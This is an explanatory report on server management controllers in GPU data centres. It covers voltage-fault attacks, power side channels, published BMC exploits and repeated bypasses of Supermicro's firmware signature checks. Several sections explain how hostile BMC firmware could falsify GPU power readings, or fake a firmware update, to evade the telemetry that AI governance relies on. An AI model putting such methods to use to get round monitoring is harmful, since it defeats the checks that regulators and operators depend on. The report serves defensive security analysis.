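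Sending the commands directly from the host didn't work, because the processor halted as soon as the regulator switched to the new setting and couldn't send the command to switch back. The BMC could keep adjusting the voltage while the host was halted.

The target was a key inside an SGX enclave. SGX (Software Guard Extensions) is an Intel feature that shields a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Researchers had already broken it in 2020 by lowering the voltage through a control inside the processor. Intel disabled that control and let remote users check, through attestation, that it was off. Chen and Oswald's attack didn't use that control, so Intel's fix didn't stop it. Attestation couldn't reveal it either, because SGX doesn't measure the BMC.

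Lowering the voltage works because it makes transistors switch more slowly. If a calculation isn't finished when the processor's clock ticks, the processor stores a wrong result. One wrong result can be enough to reveal an RSA key. The public part of the key includes an exponent *e* and a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. A correct signature *s* on a message *m* satisfies *s*ᵉ ≡ *m* (mod *N*). To save time, the processor calculates the signature separately modulo *p* and modulo *q*, then combines the two parts. If a fault spoils only the *q* part, the processor produces a wrong signature *s′* for which *s′*ᵉ − *m* is still divisible by *p* but not by *q*. The greatest common divisor of *s′*ᵉ − *m* and *N* is therefore *p*. Anyone who has the faulty signature and the message can quickly calculate *p*, and from it the rest of the key.

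Chen and Oswald automated the attack and ran it 253 times over 545 minutes. They got a fault in 194 runs, and in 66 of those the fault revealed the key, which is 26 percent of all runs, or about one key every eight minutes. When the voltage fell too far and the server crashed, a small computer wired to the power button restarted it. The key belonged to a test program that the researchers ran themselves, but the program used Intel's own cryptographic library.

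In the other experiment, Chen and Oswald raised the voltage. Intel specifies a maximum of 1.52 volts for this processor, but the regulator had no fixed limit to enforce it. They reached about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond. After they did this twice, the processor never worked again. They destroyed a second one the same way, and the whole process took seconds. They then stopped for environmental and financial reasons, so the sample is only two processors of one model.

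Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage on two more Supermicro X11 boards until they crashed, but didn't try to damage them because the boards were borrowed. On an ASRock board with a different regulator, they couldn't set a precise voltage, but they could turn the regulator off from the host. Restarting the server remotely then only put it into an endless loop, so someone had to go to the machine and disconnect its power.

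The PMFault researchers reported the attack to Intel and Supermicro in spring 2022. By their account, Supermicro accepted the problem and began looking at fixes for its X11 generation. Intel found its own server boards unaffected and didn't comment on what the attack meant for SGX. Supermicro also lent the researchers a newer X12 board, on which the attack failed. That board's BMC checked signatures on firmware updates and filtered messages to the buses, and the host had no connection to the voltage regulator. Supermicro had designed these protections before it heard about PMFault.

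Chen and Oswald considered such fixes incomplete, because a new flaw in the BMC could reopen the path. They wanted voltage regulators with a limit built into the hardware, and processors that monitor their own supply. The path is still common. In 2026, Moore found that 17 of 19 vendors offered a command for sending arbitrary I2C messages, which can reach power supplies and power-management chips. The survey doesn't show how many of those vendors filter out dangerous messages, as Supermicro does on its X12.

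### Has anyone done this to a data-centre GPU?

No one appears to have published an attack in which a BMC changes the voltage of a data-centre GPU, either to extract a secret or to destroy the chip. But GPUs do make mistakes when their voltage is too low. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of running neural networks on undervolted GPUs, gives the probability of a fault as roughly

*P* ≈ e^(−β(*V* − *V*min)),

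where *V* is the supply voltage, *V*min is the threshold voltage for the chip and β is a constant. The chance of a fault therefore rises exponentially as the safety margin shrinks. Slight undervolting adds small errors to the GPU's arithmetic, and too much of it ruins a training run.

Researchers have also deliberately caused faults in GPUs by other means. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of attacks on GPUs and protected computing, reports that the typical fault attack misuses the voltage and frequency controls that a GPU offers to software on the host. It adds that machine-learning programs tolerate random errors well but are vulnerable to precisely aimed ones. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. The attack starts from an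 ordinary program running on the GPU and does not use the BMC or alter the voltage.

Whether a BMC could do the same depends on the wiring. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* for its rack-scale GPU systems includes an IPMI command for reading and writing I2C devices, so a BMC can send messages on at least some buses in those machines. The command's existence does not show whether the GPUs' regulators are on those buses, whether they accept voltage changes, or whether the HMC or another chip filters the messages. A researcher with a GPU server could probably find out, as Chen and Oswald did for Supermicro's boards using a scanning tool they later published.

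A voltage fault could compromise a chip's root of trust as well as spoil a calculation. Chen and Oswald describe an earlier attack on AMD server processors, in which other researchers disturbed the voltage of the small security processor that acts as the chip's root of trust. With physical access to the board, they got the security processor to run their own firmware and took the secret keys that the chip uses to prove its identity. If a BMC could do this to a GPU's root of trust, an operator could run unsigned firmware or copy the attestation key without opening the case.

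### What power readings reveal

A BMC can collect information about a workload without attacking anything. On NVIDIA's recent servers, it reads each GPU's power and temperature separately. Confidential computing mode hides a tenant's code and data, but the power a chip draws still varies with its workload.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether such readings can reveal AI training. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. A classifier then distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training, which would mean around 300 false alarms in a single check of 10,000 GPUs doing other work. They took the readings through NVIDIA's software on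 the host. A BMC may not have all nine measurements, and a classifier using its readings would probably be less accurate.

Power and temperature readings can also reveal something about the model. *Energon* (2025) describes a cloud tenant who shares a GPU and tries to work out the architecture of another customer's model from these readings. The tenant needs no special privileges, because the sensors measure the whole GPU even when the cloud company has divided it between customers. An intruder in the BMC could collect similar readings for every GPU in the server without any tenant being able to see it.

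How much detail the BMC gets depends on how quickly its sensors respond. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of attacks on power systems through GPU workloads, lists sampling rates of 450 readings a second for NVIDIA's host software, 1,000 for a BMC and one for a rack's power unit. But the power figure from NVIDIA's host software is an average over one second, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), so reading it 20 times a second still smooths out brief changes. If the BMC receives a similar average from the GPU, sampling faster won't recover the lost detail.

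### False readings

These readings are useful to an administrator or a regulator only if they are true. A GPU's power reading passes from a sensor through the GPU, and usually the HMC, to the BMC, which sends it to whoever requested it. The encrypted connection protects the reading after it leaves the BMC, but not from the BMC itself. The replies in NVIDIA's documentation give the power in watts without a signature from the GPU.

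Hostile BMC firmware could report a constant, halve every reading, or replay earlier readings from a harmless job, all without defeating any cryptography. The standard format wouldn't necessarily expose an absurd value either. In a sample reply that OpenBMC developers recorded for a GB200 GPU drawing 27 watts, the stated maximum is 4,294,967 watts, which is the largest number that fits in the field.

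False readings can also have physical effects. A BMC that receives a falsely low temperature from a compromised HMC may keep the fans slow. If power-management software receives a reading that is half a rack's real power use, it may start more work there and could overload the circuit.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method assumes special hardware that stops an operator from altering the readings or inserting false ones. Current servers have no such hardware for readings that pass through the BMC. They also compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. A data centre could make the same kind of comparison with a meter that the BMC doesn't control.

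### Eight GPUs and a meter upstream

For example, a server's eight GPUs might draw 700 watts each, or 5,600 watts in total. If the processors, memory, fans and network cards draw another 2,900 watts, the whole server uses 8,500. A hostile BMC could halve the GPU readings and report 2,800 watts for the GPUs and 5,700 for the server.

A meter on the cable that feeds the server would expose the BMC's false readings within seconds. If the power supplies are 95 percent efficient, the meter shows 8,500 ÷ 0.95, or about 8,950 watts, while the BMC's figures imply only 6,000. Wasted power can't explain the difference, because the supplies would have to be just 64 percent efficient. Over a day, the BMC's figures leave out 67 kilowatt-hours of GPU use.

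A BMC could hide GPU power more effectively by reporting the correct total but attributing some of the GPUs' power to other parts. The total would then match the meter reading, and the only remaining check would be whether the other parts could use that much power. NVIDIA's example settings for a DGX H100 give a maximum of 10,200 watts for the server and 5,600 for its GPUs. If those are the real limits, the other parts can draw at most 4,600 watts. Their true draw is 2,900 watts, so the BMC could attribute up to 1,700 watts of GPU power to them without exceeding that limit.

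| Watts | True | GPU readings halved | GPU power attributed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 5,600 | 2,800 | 3,900 |
| Everything else | 2,900 | 2,900 | 4,600 |
| Server total | 8,500 | 5,700 | 8,500 |
| Implied reading on the meter | 8,950 | 6,000 | 8,950 |

With the meter in place, the BMC can still misreport the GPUs' power, but only by about 30 percent. A tighter limit would need independent measurements inside the server, such as those from a separate meter on the GPU tray.

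The meter's position also matters. If one meter serves a rack of four such servers, the crude false report from one of them makes a difference of about 8 percent to the rack's total. The meter would still reveal a discrepancy, but not which server caused it.

An ordinary power meter can't show what the GPUs were computing. They might draw 5,600 watts while training a model or while answering users' questions, and the number of calculations per watt varies with the program and the clock speed. Much faster measurements can help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that weren't in its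 training data. Training stood out mainly because the GPU briefly draws less power each time it updates the model.

Most of the useful signal was in variations slower than 20,000 cycles a second, so a cheaper probe might be enough. A rack meter that takes one reading a second is far too slow to capture it. *Bit2Watt* found that fluctuations from the GPU become smoother at each stage between the chip and the building's supply. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, with a probe on its own cable. The signals from eight GPUs sharing a power supply would be harder to separate.

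For usage reports in AI governance, who owns the meter matters as much as its speed. An operator who controls both the BMC and the meter can make their readings match. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore assume that the auditor owns the probe, which they expect would require access to the building and probably a continuous presence there.

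## How have attackers got into management controllers?

An operator already has the BMC's administrator password, but an outside intruder has to find a way in. Researchers have published many ways to do this and demonstrated nearly all of them in laboratories. Far fewer real intrusions are on public record.

The same flaws can help an operator evade chip governance. An administrator can use the BMC's functions but isn't supposed to be able to run other software on it. An operator would need such software to falsify power readings or secretly discard a firmware update, and many of the published flaws let anyone who can log in run it.

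### NVIDIA's audit of AMI's firmware

A flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware can affect more than a dozen server brands. In 2023, Tereshkin and Zabrocki of NVIDIA's security team presented an audit of AMI's firmware at the DEF CON hacker conference. They had no source code, so they worked out how the programs behaved from a copy of the finished firmware. NVIDIA reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

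One vulnerability revealed account names. The BMC compared the user name in a login request with the real one, character by character, and stopped at the first difference. It therefore took slightly longer to reject a name that began correctly, so an attacker who timed the replies could work out the name one letter at a time. An eight-letter name would take at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, each repeated often enough to time it reliably, compared with up to 26⁸ (about 209 billion) if the attacker tried every combination.

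Another flaw was a buffer overflow in the login code. The firmware copied text from the request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. Longer text overwrote data that determined what the program would run next, so an attacker could run their own code on the BMC without logging in. Modern operating systems have standard defences against this, such as loading programs at random addresses and preventing data from being run as code. The team found that AMI's firmware lacked these defences, which made the exploit easy to write. Tereshkin later also found a buffer overflow in the web server of Supermicro's BMC firmware, and Supermicro (2024) rated it critical.

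Other flaws required a login. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them, and a logged-in user could retrieve both. A second interface let a logged-in user read and change the memory of the program that handles IPMI.

### From the BMC to the host

After taking over the BMC, the NVIDIA team took over the host. They opened the remote console, changed the host's start-up options and got a command line on its operating system without a user name or password. Secure Boot, which makes a host run only signed start-up software, was off on that server. NVIDIA notes that if it had been on, an attacker could have switched it off through the start-up menus, unless the owner had set a password on them.

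The team then found a way to change the setting without using the menus. The host stores its start-up settings in a flash chip on the motherboard, and AMI's firmware had an interface that let the BMC write to that chip. The team used it to disable Secure Boot, and NVIDIA says it tested and confirmed the result. A menu password would probably not have prevented this, because the BMC changed the stored settings directly.

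An attacker who takes over a GPU server's host in this way can also choose its NVIDIA driver, which determines the version of the GSP firmware.

Some BMCs can also reach the host's memory while the host is running. HPE's iLO 4 does this through a 16-megabyte window. According to Moore, researchers used this window in 2019 to recover the encryption keys of NotPetya, a destructive malware program, from a locked machine. Another researcher read host memory through Dell's iDRAC the same year. Neither method needs software on the host, and the host's operating system can't detect either one.

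ASPEED's chips, which Supermicro and NVIDIA use, are harder to exploit in this way. In his DEF CON talk in August 2026, Moore described reading host memory from them as possible but "tricky". A host can block much of this access with its IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of memory each device may use. On the AST2600, he had found a way to write to host memory but not to read it. He called running code on the host this way "very close" on Supermicro's ASPEED boards, so he hadn't yet done it. A more established method on those machines is to start the host from a disk image that the BMC supplies, which uses only normal BMC functions.

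Attackers can also move from the host to the BMC. In 2019, researchers disclosed Pantsdown, a flaw in ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips. Both chips came with internal connections that let a program with full privileges on the host read and write all of the BMC's memory. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly describe how the internet company Cloudflare learned that some of its Quanta servers had this flaw. Cloudflare installed Quanta's patch and found no malicious activity in its BMC logs. But the BMCs had produced those logs themselves, so an intruder in control of a BMC could have kept evidence out of them.

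This matters most to companies that rent out whole machines, as many GPU providers do. In 2019, the security firm Eclypsium showed that a customer could put altered firmware on a rented server's BMC, where it would remain when the next customer arrived. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls this work CloudBorne. Attackers can also get in through the provider's management software. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud companies use to set up physical servers. A user with permission to set up a server could also send raw IPMI commands to its BMC, an ability OpenStack had meant to reserve for system administrators.

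### An address that the sender could choose

Eclypsium has been reporting flaws in MegaRAC since 2022. The first group included a default password for an account with full privileges and a way to intercept password resets. In July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let an attacker get past the login by falsifying part of a web request. AMI fixed that flaw, but Eclypsium then found a similar one, CVE-2024-54085, which it disclosed in March 2025 and describes in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. Eclypsium didn't know whether the earlier fix was incomplete or a change elsewhere in the firmware had caused the new flaw.

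Many servers have an internal network link through which programs on the host can send Redfish requests to the BMC. MegaRAC could accept requests over this link without a password, since they were supposed to come only from the server's own host. But the firmware recognised them by an address in the request, which the sender can set to anything. Someone elsewhere on the network could therefore pass off a request as the host's and create an administrator account.

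Eclypsium scored the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum, if the BMC is reachable from the internet, and between 9.4 and 9.6 if it is reachable only from a neighbouring network. It confirmed the flaw on HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for eight NVIDIA GPUs, and on an Asus server. For an ASRock Rack machine, it relied on reading the code. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists several NetApp storage products as affected.

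Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw when it published its report, but it warned that exploits were easy to write and included a working example. AMI had patches ready for server makers to pass on to owners, who had to take servers out of service to install them.

On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, citing "evidence of active exploitation". US federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the affected products. Eclypsium says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, though criminals had used such flaws to break into HPE's management controllers years earlier.

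Very little else is public. In its alert, CISA doesn't name an attacker or a victim, or say when the attacks happened, how many there were or what the attackers did with their access. GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Unknown". Eclypsium, which sells products that detect such problems, suggests that state-backed groups are interested in BMCs but offers no evidence linking any of them to this flaw. The listing is good evidence that someone exploited MegaRAC outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show that anyone used the flaw against a GPU server.

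Estimates of how many servers were at risk also vary. In March 2025, Eclypsium used the search engine Shodan to find about 1,000 MegaRAC interfaces on the public internet. In July, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 devices that appeared to run MegaRAC, based on their security certificates. Censys couldn't tell which already had the fixed versions, 12.7 and 13.5. Neither count includes servers on private networks, which an intruder who had already broken into the company could reach.

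### A login exchange that discloses too much

AMI could correct its mistake with a patch, but the weakness in IPMI, the older management standard, is part of the design, so every BMC that follows the standard has it.

When an administrator logs in over IPMI 2.0, the two sides exchange four messages so that each can prove it knows the password without sending it. The BMC goes first. Its reply contains the value

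*h* = HMAC(*K*, *v*),

where *K* is the account's password and *v* combines details that the other side already has, such as the user name and the random numbers chosen for this login. HMAC is a standard function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An administrator's software uses *h* to check that the BMC is genuine.

The BMC sends *h* to anyone who tries to log in with a valid user name. An attacker can save the reply, disconnect, and calculate HMAC(*K′*, *v*) for one guess *K′* after another on their own computer. When the result equals *h*, the guess is the password. The BMC receives only one unfinished login, so it can't count the failed guesses and lock the account.

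Dan Farmer, a security researcher, published the weakness (CVE-2013-4786) in 2013. That July, the security company Rapid7 (2013) wrote about his work, and Moore and Rapid7 released tools for testing it. Dell's advisory calls the flaw "an inherent problem with the specification", according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). An owner can switch IPMI off, but a BMC that offers IPMI 2.0 can't follow the standard without sending the password hash.

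The design also forces a BMC to store every IPMI password in a form that it can recover, because it needs the password itself to calculate *h*. A well-built website keeps only a scrambled form of each password, which it can use to check a login but can't reverse. A BMC can encrypt its passwords, but the key then has to be somewhere on the board. Moore found that Lenovo's newer controllers protect the key with a security chip on each board, while OpenBMC keeps it in a file beside the passwords. Supermicro used one key for all its machines and built it into the firmware, so anyone who downloads that firmware can decrypt a password database copied from any of them.

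The leak of this value is serious if the password is short, common or factory-set, but nearly harmless if it is long and random. Supermicro's factory passwords are ten capital letters long, so there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Researchers at Lava, a security company, estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour, which is roughly 39 billion guesses a second. At that speed, finding a random password of 16 capital letters would take up to 35,000 years.

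HPE's factory passwords are weaker. Lava's laboratory machine, which also had eight GPUs, searched every combination of eight capital letters and digits in 32 seconds. Some of the passwords on HPE's labels have eight digits and no letters, which leaves only 100 million possibilities. Moore found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations that still had such a password. Nearly all were iLO 4 models, and only six were on the public internet.

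### How many controllers are exposed

Lava scanned the public internet for the IPMI weakness on 6 May 2026. Moore did the same that summer and also examined a sample of devices inside company networks.

| | Interfaces answering IPMI | Disclosed a password-derived value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, public internet | 36,872 | 24,650 | 66.9% |
| Moore, public internet | 40,634 | 24,129 | 59.4% |
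| Moore, company networks | 72,996 | 61,817 | 84.7% |

The two internet counts agree fairly well, although Moore's slides also give 23,288 out of 50,945, or 46 percent. TechSpot reported that as many as 75,000 internet-facing controllers had the flaw, about three times either of Moore's counts. The figure of around 24,000 is better supported, but it covers only network addresses on the public internet, and most BMCs are on private networks that neither scan could reach.

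A controller that discloses the password hash hasn't necessarily been broken into, as BTW Media points out in its analysis of Lava's figures. An attacker still has to guess the password and then use it. Lava matched a common password to a named account on 2,340 of the interfaces. On another measure, 6,240 accepted an empty user name protected by a weak password. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports Lava's assessment that someone using public word lists or known factory password formats could recover a password from about a third of the captured hashes.

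Lava also tested two machines at an American company that rents out GPU servers and whose policy allows such tests. Both had current Supermicro boards and still used the factory passwords, which the researchers recovered. They did not log in, and they told the company the same day, which then closed the exposure. Neither account of the test says whether these two machines contained GPUs. Either way, a GPU provider in 2026 had left BMCs on the public internet, still set to the factory passwords printed on their labels. When Lava contacted Supermicro in June, it accepted that the attack was plausible and said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware.

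Moore's scan, which covered more than IPMI, found 126,151 hosts that answered on the public internet. Of these, 83,659 were BMCs and 27,796 were decoys that researchers and security companies had set up to attract attackers. Among the hosts that answered IPMI, 7,614 accepted a login with no user name. Another 697 completed a session with no password, using an IPMI option that turns authentication off. Owners can disable both. Redfish answered on 84,765 hosts, about twice as many as IPMI, so a network without IPMI would still have many login pages to attack.

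For comparison, a 2013 survey that Moore cites found about 100,000 exposed controllers and classified roughly 40 percent of them as vulnerable. The methods differ too much to show a trend, but the problem clearly persists 13 years later.

Moore also estimated the share of devices an attacker could enter without a password. Including his new findings raised it from 2 to 23 percent on the public internet and from 8 to 29 percent inside companies. In his later talk, he also counted default and weak passwords, and gave the increases as 8 to 21 percent on the internet and 12 to 30 percent inside companies. The internet figures look lower than they should because the totals include the decoys. Even so, owners don't seem to be more careful with BMCs on a private management network, and an intruder who gets into that network may find them easier to break into than the ones outside.

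### Moore's 123 findings

Moore reported 123 confirmed findings in August 2026, of which he rated nine critical and 14 high. They cover products from 31 vendors, including some related equipment such as Eaton's power devices and Lantronix's console servers. Most require a valid login, but he also put together four complete attacks, on three vendors' firmware, that give an attacker without a login an administrator's session.

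Several of the most serious findings concern the IPMI login. Its four messages have to arrive in order, and a BMC should stop the login if an earlier step is missing. Some BMCs didn't properly track which steps had been completed, so an attacker could open a session without proving knowledge of the password. TechSpot lists HPE, Supermicro and OpenBMC among the affected products, along with OpenBMC-based systems from H3C and NVIDIA.

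A second group of flaws affects sessions that are already open. During login, the two sides agree to sign and encrypt their messages. Each message also carries a marker showing whether it is protected. Firmware from three vendors checked only the marker, not the agreement, so it would carry out an unsigned command in a session that was meant to be secure. As with AMI's error, the firmware relied on something that the sender controls. Moore points out that separate teams had made this mistake in three different codebases.

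Vendors have also built secrets into their firmware. Anyone who downloads the firmware can extract them, and they work on every machine that uses it. In the internet scan, 13,669 hosts identified themselves with a certificate whose private key is in published firmware, so an attacker could impersonate them. Moore also found errors in the arithmetic that checks a message's length. One, in HPE's iLO, let him run code on a real controller without logging in.

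The evidence is stronger for some findings than for others. Moore tested on nine physical servers from two vendors and obtained 15 proofs that his code had run. He also ran six firmware images from four vendors in an emulator, which is software that imitates the BMC chip, and found two ways around the login. Many of the other findings come from reading code. Moore found it much easier to become a BMC administrator than to replace the firmware, and taking over the host was harder still.

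**Use of language models.** Moore used AI language models throughout the project. Between 1 July and 2 August, they processed 38 billion tokens (small pieces of text). Of these, 161 million were new text, and the rest were mostly text that the models reread. Half of the total went on measuring exposure, 10 percent on drafting advisories, 6 percent on developing exploits and 5 percent on unpacking and analysing firmware.

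The process was a loop. Software unpacked 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and converted the programs into readable code. The models looked for possible flaws and then tried to disprove each one. Moore used an emulator or real hardware to test the ones they could not disprove. Most of the possible flaws were ruled out at some stage.

Moore tested the models' reliability by giving eight of them the same part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware, for which he had a list of 12 known points. All eight found six of the points, but two others were each found by only one model. Some models exaggerated a problem, and some reported a safety check that didn't exist. He therefore compared several models' answers and rated the severity himself. Mistakes still got through. He gives five examples of suspected flaws that turned out to be harmless, of which three had reached a draft advisory and two had been sent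 to a vendor with caveats.

NVIDIA's team had studied one company's firmware. Moore covered 40 vendors in about a month of intensive work, though with years of experience and help from others. Attackers have access to similar models and can download the same firmware, so owners probably now have less time after a flawed version is released before someone exploits it.

**Fixes so far.** Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Many of the flaws had no public fix when he presented the work in August, and he left one part out of his DEF CON talk "while the vendors catch up on disclosure". *Lights Out BMC Research*, a notice from runZero, the company Moore runs, names eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, MegaRAC, iDRAC, iLO and Supermicro's firmware. It says details of each flaw will follow as the vendors' disclosure periods end.

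On 15 September, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. A week later, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) described a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 controller that gives an attacker full privileges. The project had found this flaw independently, but the flaw already had a CVE number from 2024.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

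Criminals were breaking into BMCs well before CISA listed the MegaRAC flaw. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* describes attackers who guessed administrator passwords over IPMI, then used the BMC's ordinary functions to attach a disk image remotely and encrypt or wipe the server's files with it. Moore dates another ransomware campaign, JungleSec, to 2018 and calls a login flaw from 2017 the most exploited bug in HPE's iLO.

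Lava found what may be a more recent case. The login page of one iLO 4 controller showed a ransom note that demanded 0.3 bitcoin and claimed the server's data was encrypted. Someone had evidently gained enough access to the controller to change the page, but Lava couldn't confirm that they had encrypted anything.

The best-documented implant in a BMC is iLOBleed. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, it was a rootkit in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4. A rootkit is a program that hides itself while keeping control of a machine, and this one could wipe the server's disks on command. The Iranian security firm Amnpardaz first saw it in 2020, and only in Iran, and reported it on 28 December 2021.

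iLOBleed survived the measures that administrators normally take after a break-in. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks left the BMC's firmware untouched, so the remaining option was to install new BMC firmware. But the firmware already running on the BMC carries out that update and reports the result, and in this case it included the implant. iLOBleed pretended to install the new version, reported that the upgrade had succeeded, and stayed where it was.

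No published account of a BMC intrusion describes an attack on a GPU's firmware. But attackers have already used malware, iLOBleed, that fakes a firmware update on a BMC, so an administrator or a regulator can't rely on the version number that a BMC reports for itself.

Amnpardaz noticed visible differences between the fake upgrade's login page and the genuine one, and published them so that others could check their servers. A more careful malware author could have copied the page exactly.

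Installing the latest firmware before an attack doesn't always prevent this kind of implant either, because an attacker may be able to roll iLO back to a version with a known flaw. HPE's Gen10 servers have a setting that blocks such downgrades, but HPE left it off by default, and earlier generations don't have it.

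## Why did Supermicro's firmware signature checks fail repeatedly?

Before a Supermicro BMC updates its own firmware, it checks Supermicro's signature on the new file. The check should stop everyone, including an administrator, from installing altered firmware. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro disclosed five flaws that let an administrator bypass it. Three of the five existed because Supermicro's fixes for earlier flaws were incomplete.

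None of the attacks involved forging a signature. They worked because of how the BMC decided which parts of the file to check.

### The intended check

*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the procedure, whose details vary between boards. Anton Ivanov works for Binarly, the firmware security company that found four of the five flaws.

1. An administrator uploads a firmware file. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from its own flash memory and the signature from the uploaded file.
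2. The BMC reads a table in the uploaded file that lists the regions of the firmware. These include the bootloader (the program that starts first), the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the file system. On some boards, the table marks each region as signed or unsigned. On others, every region in the table counts as signed.
3. The BMC joins the signed regions end to end and computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the result.
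4. It uses the public key to check the signature against this hash. The signature is usually RSA with a 4,096-bit key.
5. If the signature matches, the BMC writes the new firmware to its flash memory and runs it at the next start.

An attacker can't supply their own public key, because the key comes from the firmware already on the BMC. But the table comes from the uploaded file, and the BMC has to read it before it can verify the file.

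Reading unchecked data is risky even when the design is sound. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed two buffer overflows in the code that reads these files. An attacker could use a file with an oversized entry to run code on the BMC during the check. Supermicro fixed both overflows by adding size limits. Tereshkin of NVIDIA found both, as well as the first of the five signature flaws, which was harder to fix.

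### A toy image with three blocks

A firmware file might have three blocks. Block 1 is the table, block 2 is the program the device will run, and block 3 is empty. The maker signs a hash of the program, and the table lists block 2 as the block the device should hash.

An attacker copies the genuine program into block 3, puts their own program in block 2, and changes the table to point to block 3.

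| | Genuine file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, the table | "Hash block 2" | "Hash block 3" |
| Block 2, which the device runs | Maker's program | Attacker's program |
| Block 3 | Empty | Maker's program |
| What the device hashes | Maker's program | Maker's program |
| Does the signature match? | Yes | Yes |

The device computes the right hash and finds a valid signature, then runs a program it never checked. The hash depends on the bytes and their order, but not on where in the file they came from. The check works only if the device hashes the same bytes, in the same places, that it will later run.

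Supermicro already signs the table as well, but an attacker can get around this by keeping a copy of the genuine table in an empty part of the file and using an altered table that lists the copy among the regions to hash. The BMC then follows the altered table while hashing the genuine one.

A safer design is to build the list of regions into the BMC's existing firmware and ignore any list in the uploaded file. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that one Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, already worked this way and didn't have the flaw. Supermicro was using at least three versions of the check across its products, and two of them relied on the list in the uploaded file.

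### Five flaws on two kinds of board

Binarly did most of its work on two boards, the X12STW-F (X12) and the X13SEM-F (X13). The X12's table marks regions as signed or unsigned, while the X13's table lists only signed regions.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Type of check | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12 | Original design |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12 | Gap in the repair for CVE-2024-10237 |
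| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13 | Original design |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12 | Gap in the repair for CVE-2025-7937 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13 | Gap in the repair for CVE-2025-6198 |

In the original X12 flaw, the BMC found the table by searching the file for a marker and using the first match, so an attacker could put an altered table ahead of the genuine one. Binarly demonstrated this on firmware for a related board, the X12DPG-OA6, which had about 2.6 MB of unused space after the file system. Binarly inserted its own small file system, moved the genuine file system into the unused space, and changed the table to match. In an emulator, the check passed and Binarly's program ran when the BMC started.

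Supermicro's repair required every region in the table to be at an approved position and allowed only certain regions to count as signed. This assumed that an attacker would need to move regions to unapproved positions.

Binarly bypassed the repair with a single-entry table. The entry was named "bootloader", sat at an approved position and counted as signed, so it passed both tests. It contained all the genuine signed content, joined end to end. The table no longer included the location where the BMC's real bootloader belonged, so the BMC didn't hash that location, and Binarly could put its own bootloader there. Supermicro had checked each entry separately but hadn't required the table to cover everything that would run.

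The original X13 flaw was that the signature check trusted the table's contents, even though it ran inside OP-TEE, a small protected system separate from the BMC's ordinary Linux. An extra table placed earlier in the file has no effect on the X13 board, because the board always reads its table from the same position.

Binarly changed 512 bytes of a roughly 4.1 MB kernel and moved the original 512 bytes to unused space. The altered table listed the kernel in three pieces: the part before the change, the original bytes in their new place, and the part after the change. Joined together, these pieces formed the genuine kernel, so the signature matched. Binarly tested this on a physical board and used a debugging connection to confirm that the altered kernel ran.

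With its September repairs, Supermicro tried to ensure that the BMC hashed the same table it was using. On both boards, the repairs required the table to be at its proper position and one of the listed regions to cover that position. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) explains why neither repair was enough.

On the X12 board, the region covering the table didn't have to be signed. Binarly took the entry for an unsigned settings area with a listed size of zero, changed the size to one byte and placed it over the start of the table. That satisfied the new rule, but the BMC still didn't hash the altered table. Supermicro had also removed the position and signing restrictions from its first repair, so Binarly could again list regions anywhere, and it replaced the bootloader a second time.

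As one more safeguard, the X12 board compared the table with another list in the file before writing anything to flash. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an attacker could edit that list too.

The X13 board had no unsigned region available, so Binarly split the table's entry in two. The first part covered one byte of the altered table, which was enough to satisfy the rule. The second part pointed to the other 4,095 bytes in a copy of the genuine table. The BMC therefore used the altered 4,096-byte table after hashing only its first byte.

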